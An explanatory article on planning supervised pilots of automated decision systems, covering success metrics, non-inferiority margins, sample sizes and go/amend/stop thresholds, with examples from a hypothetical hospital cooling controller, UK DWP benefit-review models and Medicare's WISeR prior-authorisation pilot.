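# Success Metrics, Failure Triggers and Decision Points in Supervised Pilots of Automated Decision Systems

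## What a pilot is and why it may never end

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions previously made by people or fixed rules, or proposes them for a person to approve. Examples include a program that grants or refuses small loans and one that gives a caseworker a ranked list of files to open. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, an article for barristers, likewise uses the term for algorithmic processes with or without human input.

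A learned controller is an automated decision system that engineers have trained, on data or by trial and error, to repeatedly set the inputs of a physical or administrative process, such as the speed of a pump or the number of inspectors a city sends to each district. Nobody writes out its rules one by one, so people have to try it because they can't tell beforehand how it will behave in every situation.

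The baseline is the existing way of making decisions. People compare the new system with it and return to it if the new system goes wrong. An organisation that scraps its old controller or lets its experienced staff go during a trial therefore loses both its basis for comparison and its fallback.

A pilot is a time-limited, supervised use of a system on real work, which an organisation runs to reach a stated decision. The decision is to go (expand the system), amend (change it and test again) or stop (end it). Most of the trouble comes from having to say beforehand what the organisation will do with the results, which is much harder than running a system under supervision for three months.

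### A hospital cooling plant

A hypothetical hospital has a chilled-water plant, in which machines cool water and pumps send it round the building to carry heat away from wards and operating theatres. A controller following rules written by engineers currently sets the plant's temperatures from a few readings, such as the weather outside. A supplier offers a learned controller that would set these temperatures instead. It could save energy by letting the water run a little warmer when possible, since chillers generally draw less power that way. The danger is that warmer water leaves less spare cooling capacity when the afternoon turns hot.

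The hospital's existing controller breaches the temperature ceiling on 2% of days, or about seven days a year. Daily energy use, adjusted for weather, has a standard deviation of 12%, so if it follows a bell curve, it is more than 12% above or below the average on roughly one day in three. The hospital wants a saving of 5%.

So the saving is smaller than the ordinary noise. Suppose the learned controller saves 5%, and an engineer compares one day under it with one day under the old rules. The difference between two independent days has a standard deviation of about 17% (12% times the square root of two). In about 38 of every 100 such comparisons, the learned controller would appear to use more energy than the old rules. Both supporters and sceptics can therefore easily find days that support their view.

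### Pilots, and trials that resemble them

The hospital could try the controller in several ways, only some of which are pilots. A proof of concept tests whether a system can work at all. For example, engineers might run the controller against a simulation of the plant or last summer's records. A UK government spokesperson told The Independent that such projects are "deliberately short" and that the government does not expect all of them to become long-term. Since no real work depends on them, they tend to end on their own.

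In a shadow test, the system makes recommendations from live data, but they aren't carried out. The learned controller would compute a temperature every few minutes and the hospital would log it, while the plant kept running on the old rules. This is safe and exposes gross errors, such as absurd settings on a humid night. However, engineers can only estimate the saving, because the plant never runs at the temperatures the new controller proposes. Similarly, a shadow test of a model that selects benefit claims for review produces only a list of claims, and officials must review them to learn whether they contain errors.

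A phased rollout acts on real work and can look exactly like a pilot from outside, but the organisation has already decided to expand. It goes in stages to fix early problems while they affect few people. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of the country's state benefits, began a scheme in October 2026 that is close to the boundary between the two. The scheme requires banks to flag accounts that seem to break eligibility rules. According to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026), it starts with a "test-and-learn phase" in which the department assesses data quality, operational impacts and customer outcomes before the checks expand. But the department already expected savings of £1.2 billion by 2030/31 when it announced the first notice to banks in its press release *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*.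 This forecast does not prove that expansion is certain, but it is part of a larger savings plan that would fall short if the results ended the checks. The phase therefore looks more like the first step of a rollout than a pilot.

Without a set date for deciding whether the system should continue, a pilot is ordinary operation. Staff may monitor the system closely, but it runs until someone finds a reason to turn it off.

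A deployment is a pilot only if a result that could easily happen would end it, and someone named that result before the data came in. The result has to be a likely one because almost any deployment would end after an extreme failure. The hospital would switch off a controller that let its operating theatres overheat for a week, whatever the project was called. In a pilot, the hospital might decide in advance to stop using the controller if it saved only 1%. If the managers would keep it after a 1% saving, no saving, or even a small loss because the supplier has promised an update, they are already operating it, even if the paperwork calls it a pilot.

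### Why continuing is the default

The learned controller in a loosely planned pilot will keep running after the last day unless someone stops it. To do that, somebody has to notice the date, collect the results, argue that they are bad enough by a standard nobody wrote down, put the old controller back in charge, and take the blame if the old controller then does worse. Mixed results make that argument harder. Unless a law or a contract sets a time limit, no outsider will raise the matter either. A pilot can therefore become permanent without anyone having decided that it should, even if nobody acts in bad faith or is reluctant to abandon something they have invested in.

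### The DWP's test of a model for selecting claims

A current case shows how little an outsider may be able to tell about a pilot. In November 2026 the DWP confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help select which claims its officials should review for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the model makes no decisions about anyone's money and that staff decide every case. The model is still an automated decision system, because choosing whom to review is itself a decision that affects claimants.

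The reviews belong to a programme called Targeted Case Review. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records over a million claims reviewed between 2022 and the spring of 2025. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect the programme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

The department seems to have what it needs to design a proper pilot. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the programme, told IBTimes UK that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. If that figure holds for the claims that the department selects by its existing methods, it can serve as the baseline. The department could then require the model to reach, for instance, 30 errors per 100 reviews before it is used more widely. It could also add a guardrail metric, a quantity that must not worsen beyond a stated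 margin however good the main result looks. An obvious choice is how disproportionately the model flags older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants, since the Lab says earlier DWP tools flagged these groups disproportionately.

The department's public statements on the test are much vaguer. Its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said that it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. IBTimes UK's account does not include a figure for the expected performance, an end date or who will judge the outcome. The department may well have these details in an internal plan, but an outsider cannot tell from its public statements whether any likely result would end the test.

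A few weeks earlier, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, had asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion officials upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no referral or outcome rates and stated that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, since a case review checks whether a claim is correct, and officials review the model's selections before any fraud inquiry. But the reply does not mention the use of models to select claims for review.

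PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* describes an earlier dispute in which the department refused a parliamentary committee's request to publish specific metrics because, it said, fraudsters could exploit details of its models. The committee's chair at the time, Meg Hillier, disputed this. The concern is a fair reason to withhold the criteria a model uses to select claims, but a much weaker reason to withhold a success threshold or an end date. A fraudster who knows that the trial will stop if fewer than 30 in 100 selected claims contain an error learns almost nothing about how to avoid selection.

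The department's previous model of this kind did move from trial into operation. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* (2022) drew attention to a trial of an algorithm that looks for fraud in Universal Credit claims. The model gives a risk score to each request for an advance, which is an early payment, and flags requests that score above a cut-off for staff to review. This cut-off is unrelated to any threshold for judging how well the model works. By the time of DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), this was the department's only machine learning model in live service at scale. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* records that the department had piloted similar models for other risks, including undeclared partners and self-employment. Evidently none of those had reached the same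 stage, but that does not show whether the department had stopped them, changed them or left them running as pilots.

Figures on the advances model's impact came late. In a letter to MPs, DWP's then permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected, or about £700 a request at most. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* called this the first public disclosure of figures on the tool's impact. Whether £5 million is a good result depends on what the model cost, how many honest claimants it delayed, and how low a figure would have counted as failure. Without that failure threshold, supporters and critics can both cite the £5 million as evidence for their view.

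The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found in *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, published in October 2026, that the department tests and refines ideas before it rolls them out. The watchdog also urged the department to share lessons from innovations it had not taken forward, so some trials there do stop.

### What official guidance requires

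Governments tell their own agencies to define success before they start. *Statement 12*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, says agencies must choose several complementary metrics, because relying on a single one "could lead to false confidence", and must work out the trade-offs between them. In the agency's *Scenario 2*, a team building a tool to sort incoming letters agrees with business leaders, before any development, on measurable improvements in processing time, accuracy and staff workload. The UK's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) says evaluators who plan to compare a system with business as usual should document precisely what business as usual consists of before the system arrives. It also recommends considering random assignment, for instance by giving some users access during the pilot and others only later. In the United States, GSA's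 *AI Guide for Government* makes the move from pilot to production depend on proven value, with "clearly defined and quantified KPIs" (key performance indicators).

This advice is sound, but it covers success more fully than failure. GSA's instructions for leaving the pilot stage start from a successful pilot and include no equivalent step for an unsuccessful one. GSA does list "sunset evaluations", which judge when the organisation will no longer need the system's results, among the things to settle, but it raises them for systems moving into production. An agency could follow all of this advice, miss its target, and still have no instruction to stop.

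The UK guidance calls for evaluation plans that can accommodate changes in the system, and the Australian agency wants teams to reconsider their metrics over the system's life. Both are reasonable, since suppliers often update this kind of software. But anyone allowed to change the metric after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the system passes. A workable compromise is to let the team change the metric for future data, provided it records the date and reason, and to keep the old metric for data it has already seen.

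Central government does not always set a good example. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the UK government's plan for digital services for lacking overarching metrics for assessing delivery.

### The five parts of a pilot plan

A plan that can end in a decision has five parts, and each guards against a different way of drifting on.

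- Metrics are the quantities the organisation will measure. Naming them early prevents a quarrel afterwards about which numbers matter.
- Thresholds are the values that count as good enough or as too poor, and they prevent people from reading every result as encouraging.
- Failure triggers are conditions that oblige a named person to take a named action, which prevents a debate from dragging on while the system does harm.
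- Decision points are dates, or amounts of evidence, at which a named body must choose go, amend or stop. They prevent results from piling up on nobody's desk.
- Expiry ends the permission to operate unless someone actively renews it, and so prevents silence from counting as approval.

Putting an expiry date in the plan changes the default, so that if nobody acts by the last day, the hospital gets its old controller back the next morning. The other four parts give the people who must decide on renewal a basis for their decision. The hospital has very little such basis at present. It knows how often its existing controller breaches the ceiling and how much its energy use varies from day to day. It hopes to save 5%, but nobody has said what it will do if the saving turns out to be 4%.

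## Choosing what counts as success

The hospital can't decide what to do about a 4% saving until it has settled what the 4% refers to. A success metric is a quantity whose measured value, compared with the baseline, counts in favor of expanding the system. It has five parts. If the supplier and the hospital leave any of them undefined, they can get different results from the same pilot even when both are honest.

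- The quantity is what someone measures, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity per day.
- The population is the set of days, cases or people that count.
- The period is the stretch of time over which they count.
- The comparison is what the new system has to beat, and under what conditions.
- The smallest worthwhile effect is the smallest improvement that would justify the cost and trouble of switching.

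A controller can save electricity in one machine by using more in another. If the learned controller sends out warmer water, the ventilation fans may have to run faster to deliver the same cooling, and the fans are often on a different meter. The hospital should therefore measure the total electricity used by the chillers, cooling towers, pumps and fans.

The smallest worthwhile effect depends on the hospital's own costs, not on the supplier's forecast. If the plant uses £400,000 of electricity a year and the learned controller costs £20,000 a year to license and maintain, any saving below 5% loses money. The supplier may well be right to expect 10%, but the hospital would still rather keep its old rules if the saving were below 5%.

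### Guardrails and the non-inferiority margin

A controller could meet any energy target by cooling the building less, so the hospital also needs a guardrail metric. Its main concern is a breach of the temperature ceiling, but the existing controller breaches the ceiling on only 2% of days, or about twice in three months, which is too few to compare two controllers. The highest temperature of each day is more useful because there is a reading for every day.

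The hospital then has to set a limit on how much worse the results can be, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. Suppose its engineers and clinicians allow the average daily peak to rise by up to 0.3°C under the learned controller. The controller passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) lies below 0.3°C.

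If the daily peak has a standard deviation of 0.8°C and each controller runs for 91 days, the interval extends about 0.23°C on either side of the measured difference. A measured rise of 0.05°C passes because the interval's upper end is 0.28°C, but a rise of 0.10°C moves the upper end to 0.33°C and fails, even though the data are also compatible with no rise.

A weaker rule is to let the system pass unless the data show a statistically significant worsening. Under that rule, a system that makes things worse is more likely to pass if the pilot is small. With only ten days per controller, the interval would extend about 0.7°C either way, so a controller that made the peaks half a degree warmer would usually pass. Under the margin rule, the same pilot would nearly always fail, as it should, because the hospital would have learned very little about temperature.

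The hospital should also keep comparing new versions with the original controller. If each version is allowed to run 0.3°C warmer than the last, four upgrades could add 1.2°C without any of them failing.

A saving can be overstated when the measure of success leaves out comfort. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial of a learned controller on the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana. After adjusting for outdoor temperature, the researchers estimated a saving of 20.9% (confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). But the controller had also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. When the researchers adjusted for the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the saving that came from heating the house less, the estimate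 fell to 8.0% (4.1% to 11.9%).

They also tested model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the building that engineers fit and tune. It saved 18.1% on the first calculation and 11.3% on the second. That was less than the learned controller saved on one calculation and more on the other, though neither difference was statistically significant. Both calculations are correct, but the first suits someone who doesn't mind a cooler house, while the second suits someone who does.

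The trial measured comfort with a survey that occupants could fill in whenever they felt uncomfortable. This is a poor guardrail on its own, since a lack of responses may mean that everyone was comfortable or that uncomfortable occupants didn't fill it in.

### Comparing two controllers on one plant

The hospital has only one plant, so it can't run two controllers at the same time. Comparing this summer with last summer is easy, but it could credit the learned controller with the effects of other changes, such as a ward closing or a contractor cleaning the chillers. The Indiana trial has this weakness. Mulayim and colleagues ran the learned controller in January and February 2025 and compared it with days from the winter of 2022–23. Adjusting for weather doesn't account for two years of other changes in a house and its occupants' habits.

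Switching controllers from day to day removes most of this problem, because both run in the same season, on the same equipment and with roughly the same patients. The hospital can group the days into consecutive pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which controller goes first. Each controller then gets the same number of days, and no one can choose the easier days for the learned controller.

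The coin toss also helps with carry-over, the effect of one day's controller on the next day's result. A building stores heat. If the learned controller lets the walls and floors warm up by midnight, the cooling needed to remove that heat the next morning is counted against the old rules, and the learned controller looks more efficient than it is. If the controllers strictly alternate, every day under the learned controller follows a day under the old rules, so nobody can separate the effect of the controller from the effect of what came before it. With randomly ordered pairs, about a quarter of days follow a day under the same controller, and an engineer can check whether those days look different. If they do, the hospital can sacrifice some data to limit the carry-over, either by discarding the first hours after each handover or by running each controller for two or three days at a time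 and discarding the first day.

Weather still varies within a pair. The usual remedy is to use the old controller's records to fit a formula that predicts a day's electricity use from outdoor temperature, humidity and the day of the week. Each pilot day's use is then expressed as a percentage of the prediction. The hospital's 12% standard deviation already reflects this adjustment. Somebody has to settle on the formula before the pilot starts, because the choice can matter as much as it did in Indiana.

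The hospital must also decide how to count days when something goes wrong. Suppose the learned controller loses its network connection on ten afternoons and the plant goes back to the old rules. Dropping those days would measure how well the controller performs when nothing fails. The hospital will also have failures in normal use, so it should count every day that the coin toss assigned to the controller. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. Such failures are not rare. Mulayim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in a commercial test building, where controller failures often came from communication errors between programs rather than from the control methods. In their own trial, they excluded days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation, which left 23 days of the month.

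### How many days the pilot needs

The number of days depends on how large a saving the hospital wants to detect and how much the daily figures vary. For two equally large groups of independent days, the standard formula is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

where n is the number of days per controller, σ the standard deviation of a day's use and δ the saving to detect. The two z values express how often the hospital is willing to be wrong. Setting z₁ at 1.96 means that a controller with no effect would produce a statistically significant difference, in either direction, in 5% of pilots (a two-sided 5% error rate). Setting z₂ at 0.84 means that a controller with a true effect of δ would produce a significant result in 80% of pilots, which statisticians call 80% power.

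The difference between two averages of n days each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the result to be statistically significant with the required power, the saving δ has to be at least z₁ + z₂ = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

With σ at 12% and δ at 5%, n is 2 × 7.85 × 144/25, or 90.4. The hospital therefore needs 91 days per controller, or 182 days in all, about half a year. Small changes in the assumptions change this figure substantially.

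| Saving to detect | Daily standard deviation | Power | Days per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 80% | 23 |
| 5% | 12% | 80% | 91 |
| 5% | 12% | 90% | 122 |
| 5% | 8% | 80% | 41 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 80% | 362 |

Halving the saving that a pilot is designed to detect quadruples the number of days it needs, and a pilot meant to detect a 2.5% saving would take about two years. Improving the weather formula is much easier than waiting that long. If a better formula reduced the standard deviation from 12% to 8%, the hospital could finish in less than half the time.

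After 182 days, the measured saving will still be uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way. The pilot is large enough to distinguish a 5% saving from none, but not to prove that the saving is at least 5%. A controller that truly saves 5% will show a smaller saving in half of such pilots, so a measured 4% is an ordinary result even for a controller that should pass.

The formula also assumes that the days are independent, but a heatwave or a busy week on the wards pushes several days in the same direction. The effect on the 91-day figure depends on the design. Suppose the correlation between one day's unexplained variation and the next day's is 0.3, and that it shrinks geometrically over longer gaps. If the hospital ran one controller for a long block and then the other, it would need about 168 days per controller, because neighbouring days would partly repeat each other. If it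 pairs neighbouring days and analyses the difference within each pair, much of the shared variation cancels out, and about 64 days per controller are enough. (The factor is (1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) in the first case and 1 − 0.3 in the second.) The hospital doesn't know its correlation yet, so it would be sensible to plan for 91 days, even if fewer turn out to be enough.

From May to the end of October, the hospital will randomly assign controllers to days within 91 pairs of days. It will compare how much electricity the chillers, towers, pumps and fans use under each controller, as a percentage of the use predicted from the weather and day of the week. The smallest worthwhile saving is 5%, and the average daily peak temperature must not rise by more than 0.3°C.

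### The commercial cooling experiments

Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane tested a similar design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments at a university chiller plant and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their controller, BCOOLER, used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, in this case for lower energy use.

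Every five minutes the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. The agent had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings. It discarded combinations that broke an action constraint or seemed likely to break a reading constraint, then usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. When no safe action remained, control returned to the existing rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

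The engineers alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and similar building load, meaning the heat the plant had to remove. Matching on load is a good safeguard because it gives a controller little credit for cooling less. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building, and it kept the plant's readings within their limits about as often as Trane's rules did. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the baseline was probably harder to beat than an average plant's.

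A hospital couldn't simply adopt these results as its forecast, although they are good and come from a careful design. Luo and colleagues describe daily alternation rather than a random order, which makes carry-over beyond two hours hard to detect. They retrained the controller every day, fixed software during the trial and worked with Trane to loosen constraints that had proved too tight. The measured saving rose during the experiment, possibly because of more data, the fixes or autumn weather, but they could only guess at the reasons. The 9% and 13% savings are therefore averages over a system that kept changing, and the last version may have done better than either figure.

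The season also matters. The researchers' own breakdown shows that the controller saved most in cool weather at low load and least at high load. That is some reason to doubt their view that the results would hold across the year, which they based on both trials running as the weather moved between warm and cool. They also report each saving as a single figure. If those plants varied as much from day to day as the hypothetical hospital's does, 45 days per controller would leave an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way, so the 9% saving could be anything from 4% to 14%. The economics survey describes the evidence as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout", which seems fair.

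There has been little field testing since. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building. For homes, Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of peer-reviewed field experiments before their own. Thirty of those days came from a single test in Switzerland, published in 2025, which reported savings of 26–32% without a loss of comfort. The comparison in the commercial test building put the saving from reinforcement learning at 48%. Results range from 8% to 48%, against different baselines and in very different buildings, so the hospital has no general figure to use and will have to measure its own savings.

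The Indiana trial also shows the risk of measuring success over a short period. Most of the values the controller was learning had not settled when the month ended, so even a perfect measurement of that month would have described a controller that was still changing.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Lower electricity use is clearly good for the hospital if the temperatures hold. Many pilots have no measure that is so easy to interpret. One such pilot is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Medicare, the US public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its most visible result so far would look much the same whether the pilot was working well or badly.

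WISeR introduces prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Private insurers routinely require this, but traditional Medicare rarely did. Since January 2026, six technology companies, each in a different state, have used AI to help review requests for services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. If a doctor doesn't ask in advance, the claim is reviewed before payment instead. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

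Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first results in a research letter in JAMA in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they compared the change in the six pilot states with the change in the rest of the country, which removes any nationwide trend. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. The figure of about 20% in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* therefore fits only the second group. The underlying counts imply a fall of roughly 16% across all targeted services. TechTarget also notes that services outside the pilot showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused the fall.

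The comparison is strong. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said it chose the states for "comparison feasibility". But use of treatment is a problematic measure, because it falls whether the companies refuse only wasteful treatment or refuse treatment more or less at random. Neprash said that the researchers couldn't yet answer "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". A fall was also not much of a surprise, since AcademyHealth (2026) concludes from earlier research that prior authorisation reliably reduces use of the services it targets.

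The number of treatments is also only a rough guide to spending. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites the health research organisation KFF's finding that skin substitutes made up 83% of traditional Medicare's spending on these services in 2024, so a fall in injections could leave most of that spending unchanged.

### How the companies are paid

The payment rules make it more important to choose the right measure. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company earns money for each denial that stands. To calculate the payment, CMS starts with the average Medicare payment for the service in that area, subtracts a percentage for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, and takes 25% of the rest. It then multiplies the result by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score.

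For a service with an average payment of $1,000 and a 3% deduction, a company with a good score gets $242.50 per denial, and one with the worst score gets $218.25. A company whose score fell from good to worst would need only about 11% more denials that stand to earn as much as before. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, similarly complains about how little a low score costs a company. But CMS can also penalize a company by withholding payments or removing it from the pilot.

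The payment also depends on whether anyone overturns the denial. If a doctor resubmits successfully within 120 days or wins an appeal, the company isn't paid or has to return the money. If the patient gives up, the company is paid just as it would be for stopping a useless operation.

### CMS's case and the critics' case

CMS has a serious argument for trying its WISeR model. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also points to an earlier scheme that required prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys. Evaluators found no adverse effect on emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths. This is better evidence than a fall in ambulance journeys would have been, because the scheme could have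 made those health outcomes worse.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every denial, and doctors can resubmit as often as they like. A company gets at most one payment per patient and service and bears the cost of handling resubmissions, so it has some reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS audits the decisions, and Medicare's coverage rules stay the same. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* quotes Abe Sutton, the agency's head of innovation, telling reporters that the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

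*Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, written by health economists for The Independent, says the pilot could save money but notes that companies earn more when they deny more claims, and calls for close monitoring for harm to patients. Other critics doubt that clinicians with heavy workloads will often overrule the software. CBS News describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get an injection that used to take one trip.

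EFF sued for the government's records and has published them in batches. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 pages of them in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. According to TechTarget, the records show that in the first three months CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective action plans because of delays, technical failures and poor communication. Healthcare Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS ordered a corrective action plan from Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, for missing the required turnaround times.

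These records are good evidence that the launch went badly and that patients waited, but weaker evidence of wrong denials, because a late decision can still be correct. EFF also reports that two companies denied over 20,000 requests in three months. Like the fall in use, this number could result from companies refusing needed care or from many of the requests being wasteful, as CMS believes.

The question is also politically unsettled. The Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution opposing the pilot, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). TechTarget, citing internal documents from EFF's collection, reports that CMS still plans to add services to the pilot.

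### Measures that would separate waste from needed care

A useful measure has to come out differently under the two readings. Some of the candidates are already in CMS's plans.

| Measure | If the pilot cuts mainly waste | If it also cuts needed care | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of targeted services | Falls | Falls | Same result either way |
| Independent review of randomly chosen denials | Few wrong denials | Many wrong denials | Misses treatment that doctors no longer request |
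| Share of appeals that succeed | Low | High | Covers only people who appeal |
| Later surgery, painkiller prescriptions and emergency visits | No rise against other states | A rise | Slow, and easily diluted |
| Fall in use by strength of medical case | Mostly among weak cases | Among strong cases too | Needs clinical records and definitions fixed in advance |

CMS intends to track several of these outcomes. Its request for applications mentions audits of decisions, the outcomes of appeals, surveys of doctors and patients, and later events such as surgery, unplanned hospital admissions and deaths. CMS also promises an independent, federally funded evaluation of cost and quality, the two factors that the statute governing Medicare pilots makes relevant to expansion. But the request's section on performance measurement sets no margin for any of these outcomes, such as the largest acceptable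 rise in emergency visits.

The margin matters because CMS considers it infeasible to assess quality separately for each service and plans to rely on broader outcomes. Total deaths or hospital admissions in a state would barely change if some patients missed an injection for back pain. An evaluation that looked for a significant rise in those totals would very likely find none, whatever the companies were doing. An evaluation that followed only patients with the relevant condition, such as people with chronic back pain in the six states and elsewhere, would be much more likely to detect harm.

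Denial rates will also become harder to interpret. CMS exempts doctors from the reviews if they have made at least ten requests and at least 90% succeeded. The first exemptions are due in July 2026. As those doctors leave, doubtful requests will make up a larger share of the rest, so a company's denial rate can rise even if it judges requests the same way. Comparing spring with autumn would therefore require looking at the same group of doctors in both periods.

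Independent review of a random sample of denials is the quickest of these measures, and it needn't be expensive. Reviewers with no financial interest in the result would receive the denials mixed with approvals, with the company's decisions removed. They would judge whether each file met Medicare's rules and whether the patient needed the treatment. The second question matters because a company can correctly deny a request for a missing form even when the patient needs the treatment. If reviewers judged 10% of 400 denials to be wrong, the true share would probably lie between 7% and 13%, which is precise enough to tell a careful company from a careless one. Those 400 files are 2% of the 20,000 denials that EFF counted at two companies.

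Appeals can't replace this sample, because the people who appeal are those with the time, help and confidence to do so. The sample also can't detect a doctor who has stopped offering injections to avoid the paperwork, so the review has to be paired with a comparison of patients' later health. CMS could build on its existing audits, which already check decisions against the coverage rules. It would need to draw the files at random, hide the original decisions from reviewers, and state before opening the files what share of wrong denials would count against expanding the pilot.

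## Setting thresholds for expanding, changing or stopping

If the hospital set a single threshold for the energy saving, it would have to treat a controller that narrowly fell short the same as one that wasted electricity. Clinical trial researchers have had the same problem, and many now use two thresholds and three outcomes.

### Go, amend, stop in clinical trials

Before a large trial of a treatment, researchers often run a small pilot to find out whether enough patients will agree to take part, whether staff can deliver the treatment as planned, and whether patients will stay to the end. The pilot can be a separate study or the first stage of the large trial. The second kind is called an internal pilot, and data from its patients count towards the final result. Researchers call the rules for deciding whether to proceed after a pilot "progression criteria".

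A single pass mark works poorly for such pilots because a team can often fix slow recruitment, for instance by opening more hospitals. In *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (2017), Kerry Avery and colleagues therefore recommended replacing the strict choice between stopping and continuing with a traffic-light system, in which green means continue, amber means amend and red means stop. A trial that needs 100 patients in its first six months might continue if it recruits all 100, change its methods if it recruits 60 to 99, and close if it recruits fewer than 60.

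Three-tier criteria (red, amber and green) spread quickly. Herbert, Julious and Goodacre audited 134 trials that the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme agreed to fund between 2012 and 2016, and published the results in 2019 as *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot*. About seven in ten trials planned an internal pilot. The share of pilots with three-tier criteria rose from roughly one in eight in 2015 to roughly three in five in 2016. But the targets varied widely, and the auditors asked trial teams to justify them, especially the low ones. A team can use all three tiers and still set the red threshold so low that no plausible result would fall below it.

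Cancer researchers have already worked out the statistics for setting such thresholds. A phase II trial tests whether a drug shrinks enough tumours to justify a large trial. Researchers usually choose one response rate that would be too low and another that would be worthwhile, and the result has to rule out one of them. *A Three-Outcome Design for Phase II Clinical Trials* (Sargent, Chan and Goldberg, 2001) also allows a middle result that rules out neither, in which case researchers decide on other grounds, such as side effects. The trial can then be smaller for the same risk of a wrong conclusion, because its result doesn't always have to be conclusive.

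### Error rates in the cooling pilot

The hospital can calculate how often each threshold would lead it to the wrong decision. Its measured saving has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the hospital repeated the pilot many times, about two-thirds of the measured savings would fall within 1.8 points of the true saving.

With a go threshold of 3.5%, a controller that truly saves 5%, the smallest worthwhile saving, would pass 80% of the time, because its true saving is 1.5 points, or 0.84 standard errors, above the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it would pass only half the time. A controller that saves nothing would pass the 3.5% threshold 2.5% of the time, because measurement error would have to overstate its saving by 3.5 points, or nearly two standard errors.

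Expanding a system that isn't good enough is a false go, and ending one that is good enough is a false stop. Suppose the hospital adds a stop threshold at 1% and treats any result between 1% and 3.5% as a reason to amend.

| True saving | Go (3.5% or more measured) | Amend | Stop (under 1% measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 26% | 71% |
| 2.5% | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 5% | 80% | 19% | 1% |

The rule separates good controllers from useless ones quite well, but it is much less reliable for mediocre ones. A controller that truly saves 2.5% cuts the electricity bill by £10,000 a year and costs £20,000, yet it passes 29% of the time. With the go threshold at 5%, it would pass 8% of the time.

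The right threshold therefore depends on what each mistake costs. On the annual bill alone, 5% is the safer choice, because the hospital only breaks even on a controller that truly saves 5% and loses nothing by rejecting it. Rejecting a controller that truly saves 7% would lose the hospital £8,000 a year after the licence fee. Such a controller would miss a 5% threshold 13% of the time, but a 3.5% threshold only 2.5% of the time.

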